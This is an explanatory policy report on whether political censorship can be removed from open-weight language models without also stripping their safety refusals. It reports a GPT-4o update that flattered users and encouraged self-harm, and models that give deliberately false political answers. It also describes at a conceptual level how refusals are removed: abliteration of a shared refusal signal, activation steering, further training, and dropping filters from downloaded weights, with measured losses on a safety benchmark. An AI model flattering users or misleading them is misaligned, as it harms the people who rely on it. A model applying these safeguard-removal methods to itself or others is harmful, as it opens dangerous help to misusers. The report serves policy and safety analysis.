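# Can policy allow the removal of political censorship from AI models without allowing the removal of safeguards against dangerous use?

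## What are safeguards in an open-weight model, and what does decensoring change?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter it. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and customers can use it only through the developer's service, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Most of the capable open-weight models now come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples.

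Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but not the training code or data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The common label "open source" is therefore usually inaccurate. The weights are enough for decensoring, because anyone who has them can change how the model behaves.

Some people use that freedom to make Chinese models discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, which their developers trained them to avoid. Others use it to make models, Chinese or not, help with weapons or hacking. The work can look much the same from outside, because in both cases someone downloads a file, changes some of the numbers in it and perhaps uploads the result. A government that wants to allow the political change and stop the dangerous one has to know what a refusal is and where it is located.

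### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and a weight is a number that sets the strength of the connection between two of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in 2025, has about 117 billion parameters in a file of roughly 65 gigabytes. Everything such a model does, from grammar to chemistry to declining a request, comes from the same set of numbers, and its file contains no line such as "do not discuss Tiananmen".

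Developers set those numbers in two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, mostly text for a language model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but has not been specifically trained to handle requests.

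Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during post-training. They train the base model further on sample conversations that show the wanted behaviour, and then usually apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In the common version, people rate the model's answers and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the samples include dangerous requests and the training rewards refusals, the model also learns to refuse similar requests that were not in its training. Developers also write prompts designed to get round the refusals and train the model to refuse those too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes post-training that taught the models to refuse requests for a wide range of content, including advice on illegal acts.

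Political refusals can come from this same stage. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) lists the places where censorship can enter: the choice of training text, the sample conversations, the ratings, and instructions or filters added when the model runs. Developers can use all of these for safety too, which is the main reason it is hard for policy to allow the removal of political censorship without also allowing the removal of safeguards.

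Post-training mostly changes a model's disposition, meaning what it does when someone asks, rather than its capability, meaning what it can do at all and how well. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove. So a model that declines to describe the events of June 1989 may well have learned a usable account of them from its pretraining text. Removing the refusal lets the model give that account without teaching it any new history.

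The same reasoning applies to weapons. If pretraining gave a model a dangerous capability, meaning the ability to give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks, then only its refusals keep users from getting that help. If pretraining did not, removing the refusals gets users little more than vague or invented answers, so a small model that refuses nothing may be unpleasant but not dangerous. OpenAI tried to limit gpt-oss's capability as well as its willingness to help by filtering hazardous biological knowledge out of its pretraining data.

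### Which safeguards survive a download

Refusal training and data filtering are model-level safeguards, which are built into the weights and copied with them. System-level safeguards operate outside the weights and include filters that scan requests and answers, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring by staff or software for patterns of abuse. Closed developers rely heavily on system-level safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, for instance, that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models that are best at finding and exploiting security flaws.

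Someone who runs the weights privately needs no skill to avoid the outer layer of safeguards, because the filters are not in the weights file. When a developer does publish filters alongside its weights, Casper and colleagues call them trivial for the user to disable. OpenAI warns businesses that build on gpt-oss that they may have to recreate the protections that surround OpenAI's own products.

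| Safeguard | Where it sits | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | In the weights, as missing knowledge | Stays, unless further training supplies the knowledge |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Stays until someone alters the weights |
| Filters on requests and answers | In software around the model | Gone, unless whoever runs the model installs them |
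| Account checks and bans | In the developer's service | Gone |
| Usage monitoring | In the developer's service | Gone |
| Fixes and withdrawal | In the developer's service | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies keep working |

Political censorship has the same two layers, and the usual example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In DeepSeek's official app, filters on the company's servers monitor the conversation and interrupt or overwrite answers about Tiananmen or the status of Taiwan, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). A person who downloads R1 avoids those filters without altering the model, but the censorship trained into its weights remains. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of this trained censorship, assembled 10,030 prompts that R1 tends to censor. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, censored only about 13% of them, so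 trained censorship can differ considerably even between closely related models.

Refusal training is thus the main safeguard left in a private copy, and it is weak. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, calls it "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* But many people use open-weight models through a host, a platform that stores models for download or runs them as a service, and a host can add its own filters. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, but the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain. For that reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.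 Their framework carries some weight because the Chinese developer Z.ai, which publishes such models, co-wrote it.

### One model, two requests

Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model trained to refuse both questions about what happened at Tiananmen Square in June 1989 and requests for help making a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. A historian downloads the model and wants it to answer her question about Tiananmen. She has no interest in the weapon and might prefer that the model keep refusing to help make one, particularly if her students will use it.

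Decensoring means altering a model so that it answers political questions it was trained to refuse or answer misleadingly. Safeguard stripping means altering a model so that it no longer refuses requests for dangerous help. Both definitions depend on the alteration's effect, not its method, because the same method can have either effect or both. For example, a historian might want a model that answers questions about Tiananmen but still refuses to help build a weapon. If her alteration makes the model do both, she has decensored it and stripped its safeguards, even if she only intended to decensor it.

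An alteration is selective to the extent that it reduces political refusals while leaving safety refusals in place. Abliteration, a popular technique, edits the weights to suppress refusal in general, so there is little reason to expect it to be very selective. More careful work may do better. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) report in *Refusal Steering* that they removed a Qwen model's political refusals while it kept refusing on a standard test of harmful requests.

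The labels on altered models do not show which refusals were removed. Casper and colleagues write that people and companies have fine-tuned thousands of other developers' open-weight text models to disable safeguards. They point to searches for "uncensored" and "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the largest host of such models. "Uncensored" could fairly describe a model altered only so that it will discuss Tiananmen, or one that will discuss nerve agents.

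Yadav and colleagues treat political censorship as a subset of refusals but add that some of it involves no refusal. A model can leave facts out or describe events in the government's terms. García-Ferrero and colleagues print one such answer, in which a Qwen model praises a "healthy, positive" internet and assures the user that public discussion in China is vibrant. Suppressing refusals would not necessarily change that answer, because the model is already answering. Proper decensoring may therefore have to change what a model says as well as whether it replies, while stripping safeguards only has to change whether it replies.

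Some requests also belong to both categories. Someone who asks how to get around a state's internet controls sees the question as political speech, but a safety filter could classify it as a hacking request. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these refusals count as censorship.

Retraining a model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its safety refusals, as both Tse and colleagues and Casper and colleagues note. A company that adapts a model to legal drafting might weaken its refusals to help with weapons and never find out. A rule based only on effects would cover that company as well as people who remove safeguards on purpose. The company would be exempt if the rule considered only purpose, but the weakened model would still circulate.

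### Why release is final, and why people want it

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed or removed the copies they had already downloaded. OpenAI says in its model card that it can neither add protections nor revoke access after release.

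Hosts can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle to casual misusers, but a determined person can find another copy. National borders don't stop copies from spreading, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern. Developers have the most control when deciding whether and when to publish the weights. In 2026, Z.ai temporarily withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking skills.

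Delay has a downside, because many people have good reasons to want the weights, most obviously price. AISI compared prices on security tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. These are the developers' advertised prices, so they partly reflect commercial choices, but anyone who runs the weights on their own machines pays only for the computing.

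Another reason is privacy, since a user who runs the model locally need not send data to anyone. The US telecommunications agency NTIA stressed this benefit when it reviewed open models for the government. Researchers value access to the weights because some work on how models function internally is impossible through a developer's interface. The release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent groups do safety research on a model close to the frontier, and the same access let them alter its political behaviour.

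Open weights also make users independent of suppliers, because a downloaded model stays as it is, whereas a closed one can change or disappear overnight. In 2026, the US government ruled that only US citizens could use two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day later. A foreign business that switched from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 would no longer have depended on decisions by the US government or Anthropic, but it would have been using a model trained under Chinese political constraints. For such a business, decensoring may be part of making the model fit for use.

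Even Anthropic, which sells closed models, accepts much of this case. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls open-weight models "a public good" on the condition that they lack dangerous capabilities. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by only four to seven months, so models that meet this condition today may have successors that do not.

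Whether policy can allow decensoring but restrict the removal of safeguards therefore depends on a technical question and a legal one. The technical question is whether the two changes differ within the model itself, so that someone can remove political censorship without removing safeguards and someone else can check the result. The legal question is whether a rule can enforce that distinction when the weights are already public, the person modifying them may be anonymous or abroad, and the altered file looks like any other.

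## What political censorship do language models carry, and who has removed it?

Chinese law requires political censorship of AI services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover any such service offered to the public in mainland China. Pan and Xu describe the most important provisions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bars content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered,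 according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, by the think tank CEIAS.

The Measures do not apply to a company in Tokyo or New York that runs downloaded weights for customers there. The model such a company runs is censored only because the developer trained the censorship into the weights.

### How China tests a model's politics

A technical standard sets out how to check a model against these rules. The current version, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba's cloud company and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it. It calls for three banks of test questions:

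| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model's output avoid prohibited content? | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers acceptable |
| Does it refuse what it must refuse? | 500 | At least 95% refused (2024 version) |
| Does it answer what it must not refuse? | 500 | At most 5% refused (2024 version) |

The pass marks for refusals come from the February 2024 requirements that the standard builds on, as reported in *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025). The third test's questions have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. To pass, a developer has to teach the model to answer many of them in acceptable terms rather than refuse everything about Chinese politics. That probably helps explain why Chinese models so often give an official-sounding answer where one might expect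 a refusal.

The standard also lists 31 risks. The first group, "Socialist core values", combines political matters (subversion and separatism) with safety matters (terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography). The list does not name biological weapons or hacking, though a catch-all covers anything else that Chinese law prohibits. A developer who prepared training examples directly from this list would teach a model to refuse separatist slogans and terrorist propaganda in the same training.

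It is uncertain how strictly companies follow all this. In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that firms racing to release models will heed every guideline. But companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. Ito and Takaguchi report that shares in the Chinese company iFlytek fell nearly 10% in October 2023 after its model called Mao Zedong "narrow-minded".

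### What the models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times for most models. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models' refusal rates ranged from 0% to 2.8%.

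All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language made less difference than the model's origin. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese models refuse more only because Chinese-language text avoids sensitive topics. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weak engineering can't explain the whole gap. ChatGLM, the least restrictive Chinese model, predates the Measures, but Pan and Xu treat this as only suggestive because the model came from a university and may have differed for other reasons. Most of the models they tested date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

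Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, with a design that reveals more about what triggers a refusal. They wrote 216 lawful, non-violent political requests that varied in where the activity would happen, whether the request supported or opposed the government, and whether it involved organising other people. Within each set of requests, they changed only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often models refused the requests in English.

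| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for a petition in Canadian cities. When the request named Chinese cities instead, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

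The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often (59.7%) than requests that only expressed an opinion (32.6%). This roughly matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress posts that could bring people together. The models refused even requests to rally people in support of the government 53.7% of the time. But they also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, which is more than the earlier research would predict. Three of the four models could correctly label such criticism as non-mobilising about 95% of the time, so they were not refusing it because they mistook it for a call to protest.

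The Chinese-language results look milder at first. The gap between requests about China and the same requests about a foreign country shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 18. Yet 23% of the political answers in Chinese were deflections, against 2% in English: the model hedged heavily or steered the user to official channels while giving only part of the help. When Liu and colleagues counted those answers as failures to help, the gap rose to 32 points. Anyone who checks a decensored model by counting refusals, particularly in English, could therefore miss a lot of what remains. (The coding of the Chinese answers is still preliminary.)

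Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a developer's own content filter as refusals, and could not separate them from refusals trained into the model. The 86% figure therefore does not measure how a downloaded copy behaves, although the gap in the open-weight pair suggests that some of the behaviour remains in a downloaded copy.

### When the model answers and the answer is false

In Pan and Xu's tests, one Chinese model's answer identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another model's answer described internet censorship as lawful management that creates "a clean space" and omitted the blocking system known as the Great Firewall. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models tested. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American models'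 range, at about 8%, and some errors in any model come from a lack of knowledge rather than censorship.

To call an answer censored, then, it helps to show that the model has learned the correct one. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models for this, comparing their answers to 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored American model. The Qwen models often gave false answers but occasionally gave true ones about the same subject, which they could not have done without having learned the facts.

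Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller Qwen model originally produced 26% of the reference facts. After further training on examples of honesty unrelated to Chinese politics, it produced 73%. The new training contained none of the missing facts, so the model must already have had them.

The same experiments show that suppressing refusals is not enough, because a model can stop refusing questions and still give false answers. Casademunt and colleagues expected abliteration to lift most of the censorship from questions a model always refuses, so they favoured questions that draw false answers. Nearly every method they tried improved the answers to these questions, but none eliminated the falsehoods completely. Because they picked the questions that Qwen handled worst, their results don't show how often it misleads people in ordinary use.

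A political slant can also enter during pretraining, before anyone teaches the model what to refuse. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* (Amed and Knockel, 2025) warns that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to side with the state. A study in *Nature*, which the journalist Osmonbekov (2026) summarises in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, tested this by further training a Llama 2 model on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. The researchers also asked American models the same political questions in English and Chinese, and raters found GPT-4o's Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time. OpenAI need not have intended this. A model may therefore keep a political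 slant even after someone removes every trained political refusal, and this can happen with models from developers outside China too.

### The companies that altered DeepSeek-R1

The best-known decensoring project came from Perplexity, an American AI search company. According to eWeek, its team wrote that it could not use R1's reasoning until it had dealt with the model's bias and censorship. Perplexity named the altered model R1 1776 and published the weights.

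Perplexity trained R1 further on politically sensitive questions paired with factual answers. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*, Perplexity's staff identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 user prompts, in several languages, that had triggered censored responses. They found it hard to obtain accurate, well-reasoned answers to train on, and the company did not disclose their source. Whoever supplies those answers decides what the altered model will present as fact, and outsiders can't easily check them for a new slant without seeing them.

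Perplexity's model card for *R1 1776* calls the model "unbiased, accurate, and factual". The company tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, and human annotators and AI judges rated how likely it was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. This is a reasonable test of decensoring, and better than counting refusals, but it does not show that the model's answers are accurate. Perplexity also found that R1 1776 matched R1 on tests of mathematics and reasoning, but reported no test of whether it still refused to help with weapons or hacking.

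Microsoft made its own version of R1, called MAI-DS-R1. It wanted the model to answer questions on subjects that R1 blocked and also to produce less harmful content, so it included safety examples in the further training. Perplexity set out only to remove one government's restrictions while preserving the model's reasoning. Separate tests are needed to establish whether either model kept its safety refusals, whatever its developer intended.

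### What passes to models built from Chinese ones

Many companies adapt a Chinese model to their own language or industry without trying to remove its political censorship, and they may not know whether the adapted version still has it.

Ito and Takaguchi examined four Japanese models that three companies had built from Alibaba's Qwen. They used 300 questions from a practice set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published for developers preparing for the official tests. Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7% of the questions, the Japanese derivatives on 11.7% and Western models on 5.8%. Among the derivatives, two never refused or hedged, one did so on 11% of the questions and one on 35.7%. One derivative answered a question about Taiwan by calling the island an inseparable part of China and citing the Chinese constitution. All four derivatives had further training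 on Japanese text, so that alone does not explain why only two stopped refusing or hedging. The measurement was crude, since it searched answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot answer" and would have missed a fluent but false answer.

A result from July 2026 seems to point the other way. CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, trained a second model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a process called distillation. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that CTGT then compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of a question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

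The headline on Albergotti's article overstates this, because CTGT did not remove censorship from any model. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, the company's founder, posting as cgorlla, explains that CTGT used finance tasks to distill DeepSeek into OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The American model continued to answer political questions as it had before. The Japanese companies, by contrast, started with Chinese weights and added to them. Consistent with CTGT's result, Casademunt and colleagues noticed that a Llama model distilled from R1 produced far fewer falsehoods than R1 itself.

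So far, a model seems more likely to inherit censorship by reusing another model's weights than by training on its outputs. The evidence is thin, because CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. A student trained on DeepSeek's political answers might well adopt its political positions. CTGT also did not remove anything from the student or test requests that would trigger general safety refusals, so its experiment can't show whether Albergotti is right that if censorship is this easy to remove, other guardrails must be too.

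### Which restrictions are legitimate to remove

The case for removing state censorship is strongest where the user wants information. A student who learns who Liu Xiaobo was gains no power to hurt anyone. Pan and Xu argue that censorship most harms people who know little about Chinese politics, because they may not recognise an evasion that someone familiar with the subject would. It also affects everyday questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao. It is also hard to see what claim the Chinese government has over a conversation between a student in Osaka and a model running on the student's own computer.

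Pan and Xu use "state censorship" to mean restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out under compulsion. That definition suits a study of Chinese regulation, but it is too broad to serve as a legal test for permitted alterations. If the US Congress required developers to train models to refuse help with nerve agents, that refusal would also be government-mandated, and removing it would count as removing censorship.

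The definition also leaves out restrictions that no government ordered. In a study published in July 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, ran tests from Australia on ten commercial models. When asked for political criticism of governments, the models refused 34% of the time for countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of the time for freer countries. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but not against the leaders of China or Saudi Arabia. Llama 4 Maverick, an American open-weight model, refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, according to Osmonbekov. There were only five requests per leader, and two of the ten models refused nothing. Still, altering Llama to write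 that flyer would be much the same as altering Qwen.

This lends some support to the objection that "censorship" is just a name for restrictions one dislikes. Ito and Takaguchi concede that they can't cleanly separate Chinese political values from the norms that Western developers train into their models. Llama 2 13B refused 21.3% of their questions, partly because of how they were worded. One question was how to use false information and inflammatory rhetoric to build support for Uyghur independence. A Chinese censor would object to the independence and an American safety team to the false information, so we can't tell from the refusal whose norms the model learned.

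In some cases, though, it is possible to tell political censorship from a safeguard. One practical check, based on the method Liu and colleagues used, is to change the country in a request and see whether the model still refuses. If a model will help organise a petition in Toronto but not in Chengdu, the danger of petitions can't be the reason. It should refuse to help make a nerve agent in either city. The check can miss censorship in a model that is restrictive about politics everywhere. ByteDance's Doubao, for example, refused 61% of the requests set in foreign democracies. There can also be legitimate reasons to treat countries differently. Nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's refusals concerning Thailand and Cambodia cited laws against insulting the monarch, and a flyer that is harmless in London could put its author in a Thai prison. A warning would serve that user better than a refusal, particularly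 if she is outside Thailand, in Australia for example.

Requests for practical help are harder. Advice on organising a lawful protest is political assistance, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that Chinese models restrict such assistance more than they restrict opinion. But the same advice on gathering a crowd could help people planning a riot. Requests for help evading surveillance are harder still. One of Ito and Takaguchi's practice questions is about getting round censorship to post material that might threaten stability and cause public panic. A dissident hiding from the police and a criminal hiding from investigators may need identical instructions, so changing the name of the country will not distinguish the two cases.

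Some political refusals protect the people whom decensoring is supposed to help. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues asked models for help with authoritarian projects, including rigging elections, building a surveillance state and suppressing the opposition. The Chinese models refused 88.8% of these requests and the American ones 64.7%. Removing every refusal on political subjects as censorship would make a model more useful to historians, but also to secret police seeking help with such projects.

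A defensible permission to remove censorship would therefore have to be narrower than "political content". It could, with little risk, cover accounts of events, criticism and opinion, whichever government or company restricted them. Requests for practical help are better judged by what the user could do with the answer than by whether the subject is political.

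## Does removing political censorship also remove safety refusals?

Whether removing political censorship also removes safety refusals depends on the model and how someone alters it. A crude edit usually removes both kinds of refusal. A more careful approach removed most political refusals from one large model with no measured loss of safety refusals, but the safety test had only 100 questions. The same approach weakened the safeguards of two smaller models.

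### Why a crude edit removes both

Researchers can search a model's internal activity as it processes a request for signals that accompany a particular behaviour. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one shared signal, and that suppressing this signal stops a model from refusing. Abliteration makes the suppression permanent by changing the model's weights.

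If a model's refusals to discuss Tiananmen and to help make a nerve agent depend on the same internal signal, suppressing that signal removes both, whatever the person modifying the model intended. To remove only the political refusals, that person has to find something inside the model that only those refusals depend on.

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) suppressed a general refusal signal in eight open-weight models, each with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the models were running. On the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard safety test, the average probability of refusal fell from between 66% and 97%, depending on the model, to between 2% and 16%. They had identified the signal from harmful requests, not political ones, so the experiment shows how easily safety refusals can disappear but not whether removing political censorship has to remove them.

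### Do different refusals have different signals?

More recent work suggests that refusal involves more than the single shared signal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of hate speech, of help with crime, of professional advice and of requests that lacked necessary information. In the model they examined most closely, the signals for different kinds typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

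Joad and colleagues then suppressed the signals and counted how many refusals of harmful requests turned into answers. Suppressing a signal drawn from all 11 kinds reversed 70% to 87% of the refusals, while suppressing a signal drawn from one kind usually reversed fewer than 20%. They conclude that refusals share a common core and that each kind also has its own features.

One of the exceptions matters for decensoring. In the Qwen model, intervening on the signal for needless refusals of harmless requests also reversed 73.5% of the refusals of harmful ones. Someone who wanted only to stop the needless refusals would have removed most of the model's safeguards too. Joad and colleagues did not include political refusals among the 11 kinds they studied, so their results don't show whether censorship is like this exception or like the more typical cases.

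*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) adds some evidence that one kind of refusal can be reduced separately from others in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. Suppressing the features tied to one category of refusal mainly reduced refusals in that category. The experiment distinguished harmful requests from questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. The paper also cites work in which researchers trained a model to mark each refusal with a category and could then control the categories separately. A developer that wanted to permit decensoring could presumably train its model this way, though a clearly marked safety category might also be easier to remove.

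Political and safety refusals can look different even in a model's visible output. Cyberey and Evans studied three Qwen-based models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, but they skipped this step on 60% to 75% of politically sensitive prompts and only 2% to 5% of harmful ones. They also refused political prompts more often, with the largest model refusing 44% of them and 26% of the harmful prompts. This suggests that the models learned the two behaviours somewhat differently.

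*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, measuring political and safety signals within the same model. The two signals had a similarity close to zero in four of five small models, including a Qwen model and one derived from DeepSeek-R1. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, their similarity at an early stage of processing was 0.93 when Frank used a narrow set of political questions, but only 0.16 with a broader set. Whether political refusals look separate from safety refusals in that model therefore depends partly on which questions the researcher counts as political.

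Near-zero similarity between the two signals makes selective decensoring plausible, but both could still feed into the same later processing. Frank takes the editing experiments as evidence that safety behaviour survives a political edit, but the graded answers were all to political questions, so they can't show how the edited models would respond to a request for a weapon.

The edits also did little to make the political answers more accurate. In three models, suppressing the political signal stopped the refusals, but the number of accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. Qwen3-8B did much worse. It stopped refusing but began to give false accounts of history, for example by substituting Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen. Of its 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date and about 1% were accurate. The signal in that model seems to carry knowledge of the events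 as well as the instruction not to discuss them.

Frank also suggests that suppressing the safety signal in the same Qwen model removes political censorship, which would mean the two kinds of refusal have something in common. The graded answers support this weakly at best, because the model still refused 35% of the political questions after that edit and evaded another 23%.

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) later found that political refusals in Qwen3-8B and refusals of harmful requests in two American models follow a similar sequence, in which one small component starts the process and many later ones strengthen it. Because this compares political refusals in one model with safety refusals in others, it doesn't show whether a single model uses the same components for both.

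### The model that kept its safety refusals

The best evidence that political censorship can be removed from a model without removing its safety refusals is the Refusal Steering experiment by García-Ferrero and colleagues. They adjusted the internal activity of three Qwen3 models, one with 80 billion parameters and two with 4 billion, while the models ran, without changing the weights. They measured censorship with 340 prompts on sensitive Chinese political subjects and safety with JailbreakBench, whose 100 requests cover fraud, disinformation and illegal activities.

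The model under test answered each prompt five times, and a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, judged whether each answer was a refusal. Answers that changed the subject, left out the main facts or repeated the government's line also counted as refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct.

After the adjustment, the 80-billion-parameter model refused 23.82% of the political prompts, down from 92.35%. It refused 99% of the harmful requests both before and after. García-Ferrero and colleagues consider the political refusals fully removed, because they thought a refusal rate of 30% to 40% would be reasonable given that some of the 340 prompts could count as incitement to insurrection. A reader who regards a call to overthrow a dictatorship as political speech would say some censorship remained.

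That result was the best of eight versions they tried on the model. With the other seven, the model refused between 27% and 67% of the political prompts and between 81% and 92% of the harmful ones. With eight versions and only 100 safety questions, luck may explain part of the best version's lead, but probably not all of it, since the next best version was seven points behind on safety and much worse on politics.

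Even the best version lowered the model's score on a set of engineering questions from 76.9% to 67.7%, although its scores in mathematics and programming barely changed. The adjustment could single out politics only up to a point. When García-Ferrero and colleagues reversed it to make the model refuse more, they raised refusals of questions about world politics from 25% to 72% with only a modest effect on ordinary requests. When they pushed that rate towards 100%, the model refused most ordinary requests as well.

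The two small models lost many of their safety refusals. One model's refusal rate on the harmful requests fell from 98% to 78%, and the other's fell from 99% to 55%. García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that a large model can represent different kinds of refusal separately, while a small one compresses them together. That is a reasonable guess, but three models from one family can't confirm it, and the large one also had a different internal design. Frank's measurements are evidence against it, since the political and safety signals looked almost unrelated in several models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

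### Putting a number on selectivity

The table gives refusals per 100 prompts of each kind, rounded to whole numbers. The first three rows come from the experiment by García-Ferrero and colleagues. The last row is an invented example of a crude edit, with a drop in safety refusals similar to those Cyberey and Evans measured.

| Alteration | Political refusals, before and after | Safety refusals, before and after | Political refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Selectivity |
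|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective, 80-billion-parameter model | 92 → 24 | 99 → 99 | 74% | 0% | 74 |
| Same approach, first small model | 81 → 35 | 98 → 78 | 57% | 20% | 37 |
| Same approach, second small model | 89 → 33 | 99 → 55 | 63% | 44% | 19 |
| Crude edit (invented) | 92 → 5 | 99 → 5 | 95% | 95% | 0 |

Selectivity here is the percentage of political refusals an alteration removed minus the percentage of safety refusals it removed. In the first row, the alteration removed 68 of the 92 political refusals (74%) and no safety refusals, so its selectivity is 74. The crude edit removed the largest share of political refusals but an equal share of safety refusals, so its selectivity is zero.

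A regulator shouldn't rely on that single number. An alteration that removed every political refusal and 20% of the safety refusals would score 80, higher than the first row, but the model would then answer about one in five of the dangerous requests it used to refuse. An alteration that did nothing would score zero, the same as the crude edit. A better rule would set a minimum for the safety refusals that must remain and let the modifier decide how much political censorship to remove.

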